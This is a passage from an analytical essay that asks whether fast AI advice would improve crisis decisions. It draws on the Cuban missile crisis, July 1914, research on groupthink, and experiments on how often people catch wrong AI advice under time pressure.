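On Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter hinting that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On Saturday he sent another, demanding that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. That day a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba, killing its pilot. ExComm decided to answer Friday's letter and ignore Saturday's. In the evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, offered a public promise not to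 invade, and privately assured him that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm did not know about that assurance. On Sunday morning Khrushchev accepted.

### What the extra days changed

The recordings largely support Kennedy's remark. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared transcripts from 16 and 27 October and found that the advisers seemed more hawkish overall on the first day. They spent much of 16 October discussing the merits of an air strike and much of 27 October discussing diplomacy. By then, Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading the missiles in Turkey. He had asked Rusk to prepare a statement in which the head of the United Nations would propose such a trade, in case he needed it.

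However, nobody had to make a final decision on 16 October. Advisers who know they have several days can argue for a strike just to test the argument. Kennedy might have been more cautious that day if he had been about to give the order.

In the same interview, Kennedy said that several members of Congress had suggested a different response when he briefed them on the Monday, shortly before his speech. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had also had five days to examine the alternatives. This is a rough natural experiment, in which two groups of politicians considered the same crisis for very different lengths of time. But the members of Congress were not a random sample, and they did not bear responsibility for the result.

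McNamara had already raised the idea of a blockade at the first meeting, so ExComm's members spent the time finding out what a strike would involve and persuading each other. Kennedy recalled that the 15 or so people he consulted often changed their minds. Ten more options from an AI on Tuesday might have added little. An accurate estimate of how many missiles a strike would miss would have been far more useful, and ExComm had no clear answer to that until the weekend.

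More days also meant more exhaustion. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later wrote that fatigue could numb people's good sense, and he remembered a rancorous meeting on the night of 27 October. George Ball, the under secretary of state, remembered that the advocates of military action grew fiercer and more united. But Welch and Blight found no shouting, lost tempers or long quarrels in that day's transcript, and the advocates of a strike said relatively little. The recordings do not cover every conversation, but they are better evidence than memories from decades later.

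### What a fast adviser would have known

If ExComm had had an AI adviser on 16 October that could answer any question in a minute, using the same intelligence that the members had, the adviser could have shortened some of the delays but not others.

| What took time | How long it took | Could faster advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing western Cuba | Over a month without direct flights | No |
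| Reading the photographs | About a day | Yes |
| Thinking of a blockade | Less than a day | Barely |
| Working out what a strike would miss | Most of a week | Partly |
| Winning over the advisers | Five or six days | Perhaps |
| Getting Khrushchev's agreement | Six days after the speech | Not much |

The longest delay came before the crisis began. According to the National Security Archive, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had barred U-2 flights directly over Cuba from 10 September because they feared an incident. Faster AI analysis could not have shortened this delay, because the photographs had not been taken. The political scientist Alexander George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, considers it fortunate that the White House relented when it did, because the flight of 14 October found the missiles before they were ready. That flight gave Kennedy days to deliberate,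 which was more time than faster advice could plausibly have given him.

The photographs left important questions open. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962), officials could not tell that day whether any missiles were operational, because the missiles needed hard, stable launching platforms and the photographs could not confirm that these were in place. Kennedy asked every day whether the nuclear warheads had arrived, and intelligence officers never established whether they had. An AI adviser could have estimated the probability that the warheads were there, but Kennedy would still not have known.

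The worst gaps in American intelligence were in things nobody thought to ask about. It estimated that around 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, when there were about 42,000, and failed to establish that they had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how historians learned of those weapons only at conferences with Soviet and Cuban veterans that began in the late 1980s. When McNamara heard in 1992 about the nuclear-armed artillery, he called it "horrifying" and said an invasion would almost certainly have started a nuclear war.

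Kennedy and his advisers agreed on 21 October that any military action must include invading and occupying Cuba. The first landing forces could have arrived within seven days of an air attack, and the plans eventually involved 90,000 troops, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. An AI adviser that recommended a strike would therefore have set off an invasion whose main danger was missing from its data, whether it gave that advice on Tuesday or took a week.

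ExComm's members did not learn of those weapons in six days of discussion either, but their deliberation led to a choice that did not depend on knowing about them. Kennedy explained that the blockade meant "starting in a sense at a minimum place", with stronger measures available if it failed. A strike would have committed him much further before he learned how Khrushchev would react.

A fast AI adviser might have favoured the blockade for the same reason, but only if it had been designed to rank reversible options above those that destroyed the most missiles.

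### The case against waiting

Kennedy also thought government could be too slow. In the interview in which he praised the five days of debate, he complained that in 1961 an answer to a Soviet memorandum had taken many weeks to get through the State Department and be agreed with the British, French and Germans. He said a president had to push officials to move faster, or "you can wait while the world collapses".

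Waiting gave the Soviet Union time to ready its missiles in Cuba. On Friday 19 October the CIA reported that two of the three medium-range missile sites were operational, so the deadline McNamara had set on Tuesday was already passing before Kennedy made his choice. Judging by the figures from Sunday, a strike on Wednesday would very probably have missed some of the missiles, which weakens the argument that deliberation lost the United States its last chance to strike before they could fire back.

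The missed deadline also shows how uncertain such deadlines can be. Welch and Blight note that ExComm was confused about what "operational" meant. If Kennedy had treated McNamara's deadline as fixed, he would have had to attack while only a minority supported the blockade.

A few days later Kennedy turned down extra time. On 24 October U Thant, the head of the United Nations, proposed that the Soviet Union suspend arms shipments and the United States suspend the blockade for two or three weeks while they negotiated. Khrushchev accepted at once. Kennedy refused because work on the missile sites would have been able to continue during the talks, weakening his position each day.

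Waiting was also dangerous because accidents could happen in the meantime. Soviet generals in Cuba shot down the U-2 on 27 October against Khrushchev's orders. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo after an American destroyer dropped depth charges on it. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, announced their raised alert in plain language instead of code, apparently to intimidate the Soviet Union. McNamara learned of this only in 1987. Dobbs argues that such events were far more dangerous than either leader's decisions.

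A simple calculation shows when another day of discussion is worth this risk. Let *g* be the increase in the chance that the leader picks the safer option, *d* the difference in the risk of war between the two options, and *h* the chance that an accident starts a war that day. Waiting reduces the overall danger, roughly, if

*g* × *d* > *h*.

Suppose a strike carries a 30% chance of war and a blockade 10%, so *d* is 20 percentage points. If another day makes the leader 10 points more likely to choose the blockade, it lowers the chance of war by 2 points. The extra day is worth taking only if the risk of a fatal accident that day is below 2%.

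In the first week *h* was probably low, because the Soviet Union did not know that the Americans had found its missiles. Kennedy protected that secret by keeping to his public schedule, which included campaign rallies and a meeting with the Soviet foreign minister. After his speech, ships, submarines and aircraft from the two sides were operating close together, and *h* rose. Faster staff work could then have helped in a different way, by letting the leaders settle sooner. The transcript of 27 October suggests Kennedy felt this urgency.

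Another weakness of the usual lesson is that the people who first taught it had taken part in the crisis. Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, another White House aide, wrote early histories, and Morgan notes that Robert Kennedy drafted his memoir to help his own campaign for president. These books describe calm, skilful management. Later historians, with access to American recordings and some Soviet records, are more inclined to see the outcome as lucky. But the recordings also show President Kennedy looking for a compromise more persistently than his admirers had admitted, which strengthens the case for deliberation in one respect.

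### More time, worse outcome: July 1914

Europe's leaders had more time in the summer of 1914 than Kennedy had during the missile crisis, but they still went to war. Thirty-seven days passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June and Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it 48 hours to reply. As late as 28 July, the German Kaiser wrote that there was no longer any reason for war.

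Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, studied how pressure affected these leaders. He compared Austro-Hungarian, British, French, German and Russian diplomatic documents written up to 28 July with those from the final week. He expected leaders under greater stress to mention time more often and to worry more about the immediate future than the distant one.

His later summary, quoted in George's *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986), supports this. As the crisis intensified, the number of messages grew enormously, and leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit what they expected or wanted. They saw their own choices narrowing but believed their opponents were still free to stop the war. As a result, they felt less and less responsible for what they did.

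Fast advice could have helped with some of this. On 25 July Tsar Nicholas II approved a list of forces to mobilise and added the Baltic fleet by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. The Kaiser then gave the Russian boats in the Baltic as his reason for ordering his own fleet home. A program that checked orders for their effect on other countries might have caught the Tsar's addition in seconds. Software could also have sorted the many messages, but it could not have made anyone believe the unwelcome ones.

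The generals of 1914 already had instant recommendations in their detailed mobilisation plans. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it was impossible because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. George warns that the less time officials have, the more likely they are to apply a ready-made plan mechanically to a situation it does not fit. An AI system that could draw up a new plan in an hour might have given the Kaiser a real alternative, but one that only retrieved the existing plan faster would have made things worse.

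Holsti also considered whether the ability to delay would have prevented the war. No country in 1914 could have crippled another with a sudden attack, so each could safely have waited. But in the last week before the war, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could launch such an attack and intended to. He concluded that being able to wait helps only if leaders expect to gain from waiting and believe their rivals do too.

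Extra time might also have made no difference. The political scientist Jack Levy argued that war was already likely when the archduke died, because alliances, interests and domestic politics left leaders few options. Holsti himself cites Theodore Abel's older argument that governments decide on war calmly and long before the fighting starts. If either is right, July 1914 is weak evidence that more time would have kept the peace, though it is still good evidence of how people behave when they feel short of time.

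### Stress and the wish to be finished

George's review of psychological research suggests that time pressure doesn't always harm judgment. Moderate stress can improve performance by making people more alert, and stress does harm only when it becomes too strong or lasts too long. Detailed studies of several governments found that the quality of their decisions often stayed the same or improved during crises, although the researchers had no direct measure of stress.

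A little extra time may help leaders get past a bad first reaction. When President Truman learned that China had entered the Korean War, he blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with it. George thinks such defensive reactions can be harmless, or even useful, if there is time to recover from them.

But leaders may not use the time. George describes a habit called bolstering, in which someone facing a painful choice talks up one option and runs down the rest until the decision seems easy. People who do this may rush to a decision to end the discomfort, even when they have hours left to seek more advice. Quick advice could encourage bolstering, because a leader desperate to be finished would have a recommendation to agree with almost immediately.

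### Whether procedure matters more than time

The Bay of Pigs is the strongest evidence against the idea that time alone leads to better decisions. In April 1961 Kennedy let the CIA land a force of exiles in Cuba, where Castro's army quickly defeated them. He had been president for nearly three months by then, far longer than the six days he took to choose a response to the missile crisis in 1962. He recalled that his advisers had been unanimous and wrong. In 1962 they were sharply divided at first.

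Irving Janis, the psychologist who popularized the idea of groupthink, attributed the contrast to how the group worked. He thought close-knit groups under stress fall into groupthink because agreement comforts their members. In Janis's account, Kennedy avoided this in 1962 by having his advisers examine every option and its drawbacks, and by staying away from some of their meetings so they would speak freely.

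Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested this idea on 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making:

- overlooking alternatives
- overlooking objectives
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting information selectively
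- never reconsidering rejected options
- failing to plan for putting the choice into effect and for setbacks

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both measures.

This is some of the best evidence that sound procedure leads to better outcomes, but 19 cases are very few. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and even a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. The same pattern could also arise because easy crises give leaders a better chance of both a careful discussion and a good result.

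Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis, its best-documented case. He argued that new evidence showed Herek and colleagues' sources to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for judging decisions. If admirers' histories make a successful president's meetings sound more careful than they were, the link between good procedure and good outcomes will look stronger than it is. Herek and colleagues returned to the case in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

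The transcript that Welch had earlier studied with Blight partly supports his criticism. On 27 October, the group speculated only once about the events that could lead to a major war with the Soviet Union. Kennedy also kept the assurance about Turkey and his fallback plan secret from most of ExComm. Welch and Blight agree with Janis that the group avoided groupthink, but they suggest this may no longer have mattered by then, because the president was making the key decisions with one or two people. The six days of group discussion can better explain why he chose a blockade than how the crisis ended.

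Schafer and Crichlow (2002) looked beyond the original sample in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examining 31 cases from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts judging the outcomes. Outcomes were related to both how a group was organised and how well it handled information. The situation the group faced mattered very little to the outcome or to how well it handled information. If a short deadline counts as part of the situation, this suggests that well-organised groups can cope with one.

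An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), examined the 19 crises for causes of poor information handling. It found five, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure. None was a shortage of time. So a rule that the leader speaks last may improve her decision more than an AI system that gives her 19 more minutes.

### When quick judgment works

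Some experts decide well in seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a type of fire, thought of something that had worked before, and imagined doing it. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or tried the next idea. Klein and his colleagues also found that playing fast worsened strong chess players' moves less than weaker players' moves.

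Klein's research suggests that a good decision doesn't require a list of alternatives. A fire commander who stops to compare five plans may lose the building. But Klein's experts still deliberate briefly, because they test their first idea before acting on it.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, to establish when people should trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns that can be learned, and the person must have had plenty of practice with clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters do not.

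Few heads of government face more than a handful of serious crises, and what they learn from one may be wrong. The American success in Cuba was partly due to luck, but Dobbs describes how officials came away believing they had mastered sending careful military signals. When they tried this in Vietnam by gradually increasing the bombing, North Vietnam escalated in return.

Some people around a leader do have suitable experience. The analysts who recognised the missile sites had studied many photographs and could often check their work against later ones. Air-defence crews, who may have only minutes to act, drill constantly but seldom face a real attack.

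Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, may have been the ExComm member most like a fire commander. On 27 October, when Kennedy expected Khrushchev to insist on a public trade for the missiles in Turkey, Thompson argued that he might settle for less. Welch and Blight credit him as the only member who judged the Soviet position accurately. But the secret assurance about Turkey gave Khrushchev most of what he had asked for, so Thompson's judgment was never properly tested.

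The same two conditions apply to an AI adviser. A model can study every recorded crisis, which no ambassador could, but there have been very few nuclear confrontations, and there is no record of what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered the strike. George recommended that leaders rehearse crises in realistic exercises, and such exercises could give both people and models far more practice. But the feedback would depend on the designers' assumptions, which could be wrong. If American officials had designed an exercise in 1962, they would probably have assumed that Soviet troops in Cuba had no nuclear weapons, when in fact they did.

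## Whether people catch wrong advice when time is short

Suppose the program at the port is wrong. The warships are only escorting a merchant vessel, and warning shots could start a fight. Critics of fast advice expect the leader to miss the error in her hurry, while sceptics expect her to distrust the program whether it is right or wrong. Researchers can't test heads of government in real crises, but they have given students, pathologists, cadets and others advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they caught the errors. Only some of these experiments can show whether time makes a difference, because the rest don't compare people with and without a deadline.

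### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe three experiments with seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people conclude that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, as anyone can confirm by adding up the prices.

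Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help and could ignore its advice. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

In the first study, 359 people worked in a university laboratory without a time limit. Those with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

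The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some people who followed its bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about one puzzle in seven, is a better measure of the harm.

The second study gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle. Unaided accuracy on that puzzle was 46.9% without a time limit and 32.6% with one. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

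Without a time limit, the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With a 30-second limit, they solved 71.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

The deadline did not reliably change how selectively people followed right advice over wrong advice. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed right advice 80.3% of the time and wrong advice 74.6% of the time without a limit, compared with 67.4% and 72.3% with one. Rushed people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but the change in selectivity was small enough to be due to chance. Some may also have run out of time before they could type the chatbot's answer.

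People caught errors poorly even when they had unlimited time, which is a problem for the hopeful view of faster advice. If people with no deadline accept three-quarters of the wrong advice they ask for, giving a leader 49 minutes instead of 30 may not help her much unless something makes her check the advice.

In the third study, people rejected wrong advice more often when they were paid for right answers and told immediately whether each answer was right. None of the 450 participants had a time limit. The 238 who received payment and feedback earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer. They still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

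Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it's unclear which of them caused the effect. A leader in a crisis has a much stronger incentive than 20 cents, but she won't learn within seconds whether her last decision was right. If the effect came mostly from the feedback, the result gives little reason to think that high stakes would make her more careful. Her level of confidence wouldn't help her much to spot wrong advice either, since participants were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

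### How often advice has to be right

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. Break-even reliability is how often advice must be right for people who use it to do as well as people without it. Shaw and Nave do not calculate it, but readers can do so using the study's scores.

Let *U* be the score people get unaided, *R* their score when the advice is right, and *W* their score when it is wrong. If the advice is right with probability *p*, people who have it score *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Setting this equal to *U* gives the break-even reliability:

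*p* = (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

For frequent users in the second study without a time limit, this is (46.9 − 20.4) / (80.0 − 20.4), or about 44%. With 30 seconds per puzzle, it is (32.6 − 12.1) / (71.3 − 12.1), or about 35%. The table includes the other two studies.

| Group | Unaided | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, everyone with a chatbot | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
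| Study 2, frequent users, no limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
| Study 2, frequent users, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Study 3, frequent users, no reward | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 31% |
| Study 3, frequent users, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 53% |

If a chatbot were right only 40% of the time, frequent users without a deadline would solve about 44% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than the 47% that people solved alone. With the same chatbot and a 30-second deadline, they would solve about 36%, more than the 33% that people solved alone.

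This happens because hurried people do so badly on their own. The deadline cut unaided accuracy by 14 points, but it cut frequent users' scores by only 8 or 9, whether the advice was right or wrong. So there is a case for giving fast advice to someone with no time to think, even if the advice is mediocre.

The difference between 44% and 35% is much less certain than it looks, because the scores with advice cover only people who chose to use the chatbot at least twice, while the unaided scores cover everyone. People who seldom or never used it scored 51.5% without a time limit and 34.0% with one, so the frequent users were probably a little worse than average without advice. A rough correction for this lowers the two figures to about 40% and 33%.

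Each person in the second study solved only one puzzle unaided, so chance could easily have made either break-even figure ten points too high or too low. The three groups that had neither a deadline nor a reward should have given similar results, but theirs range from 31% to 44%, a wider gap than the one between the hurried and unhurried groups.

Another comparison includes everyone in the second study, so it doesn't depend on who chose to use the chatbot. With a chatbot that was right about half the time, people without a deadline solved 51.9% of the puzzles, five points more than they did unaided. People with a deadline solved 38.9%, a gain of six points. On this measure, mediocre advice helped both groups about equally.

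The effect of effort is easier to see. People who received rewards and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.3% with the chatbot, so they gained nothing from it. Someone who thinks carefully needs a better adviser than someone who doesn't, so a head of government with an experienced staff and an hour to decide should demand more of a program than a duty officer alone at night with ten minutes.

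### Why rare errors matter more than the average

Break-even reliability treats every mistake as equally bad, but in a crisis one mistake may matter more than all the others combined.

Suppose a program is right 95% of the time and hurried people use it as they did in the second study. They would get about 68% of their answers right, more than twice as many as they would alone. But when the program was wrong, they would be right only 12% of the time, compared with 33% without its advice. These cases are too rare to affect the average much.

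The formula can take this into account. Suppose that each extra mistake people make because of wrong advice does *c* times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. The advice is still worth having if

*p*(*R* − *U*) > *c*(1 − *p*)(*U* − *W*).

With the hurried group's scores and a program that is right 95% of the time, this holds as long as *c* is below about 36. That would be good enough for planning patrols, where one wasted trip is about as bad as another. It wouldn't be if the program mostly went wrong in unusual situations, such as a false missile warning, where a mistake could be thousands of times worse than an ordinary one. A commander could sensibly rely on the same program for patrols and ignore it when missiles might be on the way.

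Some evidence also supports the critics' fear that people check a reliable program less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who concluded that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people still seldom caught its errors. If it had been wrong one time in 20, they would have had even less practice at catching them, and the 12% might have been lower.

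### Pathologists and hotel reviews

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment, tested 28 professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

The experts relied on the AI slightly more when they faced a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance was 0.48 without a countdown and 0.54 with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

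The countdown did not increase the number of serious errors. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of genetic test, so the researchers counted how often an expert whose estimate had been on the correct side of that threshold moved to the wrong side with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in each group. The errors seemed larger with the countdown, missing the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with only 19 errors in each group, that difference could be chance. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI.

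On average, the AI made the experts more accurate and seemed to reduce the effect of the countdown. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it. But wrong AI estimates moved 38 correct assessments to the wrong side of the 25% line, while right estimates corrected only 29 errors.

In another experiment, time pressure clearly did harm. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. The AI was right about half the reviews. For some reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they gave the right answer within 30 seconds.

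When the AI's verdict came with a written explanation, the time limit made people significantly worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. ChatGPT wrote these explanations on request and could produce one for either verdict. Without an explanation, the limit mainly made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

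People also hurried more than they needed to, as leaders can in a crisis. They took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, but only about 20 seconds when the limit was 30 seconds.

When Haduong and Smith instead took money away for wrong answers, people spent 40% longer on their first judgment but did hardly any better. This may be because the reviews contain little that extra care could detect, since people usually judge them correctly only about 55% of the time.

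Haduong and Smith's participants became less selective under time pressure, but Shaw and Nave's did not. One possible reason is that people in the hotel experiment had to answer before they saw any advice, so they had a judgment of their own to abandon when rushed. Many of the puzzle-solvers may never have formed one. Earlier findings on time pressure are also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

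### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

Military training might help people catch errors quickly. In their aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds per aircraft before they received advice.

The members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better calibrated. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

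Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. As a share of all trials, including those where the advice was right, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

The 45% rate of algorithm aversion, similar in both groups, is also a share of all trials. The algorithm was right in roughly half of them, so people kept their first answer in about nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many of those first answers were probably already right.

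The practice rounds, in which cadets were wrong 23% of the time and the public 48%, allow a rough estimate of real aversion. If each group was wrong as often in the timed rounds, about half the cadets who needed correcting kept their wrong answer, compared with about four-fifths of the members of the public who did. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice. The two matching figures of 45% would have hidden their advantage in accepting right advice.

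Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI much more familiar. The cadets had also volunteered, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey.

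The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' approach is usually sensible, because a well-tested system should be right more often, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, so the label was no guide to accuracy. Officers who learn to trust tested systems could be misled in the same way in a crisis that the testers did not anticipate.

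In the experiment, trained people rejected most wrong advice after a few seconds with an image. Everyone faced a time limit, so the experiment can't show whether they would do better with several minutes.

### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real military decisions. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI target-selection system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted (Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*), they found strong algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias that many people fear.

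Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

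These results are good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. They are weaker evidence that soldiers catch a machine's mistakes, because the experiments compared approval rates for intelligence from people and from AI. Suppose 90 of 100 recommended strikes are sound and ten are not. If officers approve 80% of both kinds when the advice comes from a person and 60% of both kinds when it comes from an AI, their extra caution prevents two bad strikes and 18 sound ones. They would be more reluctant to use force, which may be good, but no better at spotting errors.

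For the same reason, it isn't clear whether the extra information improved people's judgment or just reassured them. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a richer display made people more willing to agree with an AI without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. An experiment also can't easily reproduce months of routine approvals, so aversion among people who are new to a system doesn't rule out complacency among those who have used it every day for a year.

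### Whether a person improves on the machine

Keeping a person in charge is supposed to combine human judgment with a machine's speed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, looked for evidence of this. It distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. On average there was no synergy, and the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

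Shaw and Nave's results show how a deadline can affect whether people catch wrong advice. On its own, their chatbot would have been right about half the time.

| Condition | People alone | Chatbot alone | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (study 2) | 46.9% | About 50% | 51.9% |
| 30 seconds (study 2) | 32.6% | About 50% | 38.9% |
| No limit, reward and feedback (study 3) | 64.2% | About 50% | 63.3% |

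The hurried group did better with the chatbot than without it, but would have done even better by copying all its answers. People who received rewards and feedback would have done about as well if they had ignored the chatbot.

A person improves on a machine only by correcting more of its errors than she introduces. In the earlier notation, with scores written as fractions, this means that

(1 − *p*)*W* > *p*(1 − *R*).

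Frequent users without a time limit did better with the chatbot than it did alone if it was right less than about 50% of the time. They did better than they would have alone if it was right at least 44% of the time, so the combination beat both only in the very narrow range from 44% to about 50%. With rewards and feedback, the range was 53% to 73%. With the 30-second limit there was no such range, because users gained from the chatbot only if it was right more than 35% of the time but improved on it only if it was right less than 30% of the time.

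These ranges assume that people would treat a better or worse chatbot the same way, which they might not, and they depend on the same uncertain scores as the break-even figures. But they suggest that a hurried person is a poor safeguard against the errors of a machine that is usually right. The case for keeping her in charge could still rest on accountability, or on the chance that the few errors she catches are the worst ones, but not on better average accuracy.

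### Questions without a checkable answer

Researchers could score the advice as right or wrong in all these experiments except *Black Box Warfare*. Nobody can score a recommendation to fire warning shots that way, so the leader could not tell whether the program's reliability on such questions was above or below break-even.

She could check some parts of the advice more easily than others. Whether the ships are escorting a merchant vessel is a factual question, much like identifying an aircraft, and someone could answer it by looking at a radar track or phoning the shipping company. Whether the rival would back down after a warning shot is a prediction about people who may not have decided yet. The experiments are a reasonable guide to how well her staff would catch factual errors, but they help much less with the prediction.

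The harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, were the most like a crisis, but Kahn and colleagues did not score them. The hotel review experiment may be the next best comparison, since people could barely tell genuine reviews from fakes. Time pressure did make people use advice less well there. If this is typical, a deadline may do the most damage when people have no good way to check the advice.

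The deadlines were also very different from those in most crises. Seven seconds may be close to the time an air-defence crew has to read a display, but the leader at the port has up to 49 minutes and several advisers. For factual questions, her position is probably closer to that of the participants with no time limit. They missed most of the wrong answers too, but they were working alone, and nobody was assigned to look for mistakes.

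People may also trust machines less on questions of judgment. Haduong and Smith cite research by Castelo and colleagues, who found more algorithm aversion in subjective tasks, such as predicting how a speed date would go, than in objective ones, such as predicting financial outcomes. If leaders do the same, they would question the program's recommendation to fire more readily than its statement that the ships were preparing to attack. An error in that statement could then determine the decision, because advisers might argue for an hour about how to respond without ever asking whether an attack was coming.

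## Whether the fast advice is sound: planning trials and simulated crises

People who miss most wrong advice are still fairly safe if the advice is seldom wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot got about half its puzzles wrong because they had instructed it to. A program that plans air strikes or advises a head of government could be far more reliable, or less reliable. The US Air Force has measured the quality of some fast military plans. Political advice is harder to measure because there are no established correct answers to compare it with, so researchers have mostly recorded what language models choose in simulated crises and argued about what the choices mean.

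### Fast plans in the Air Force trials

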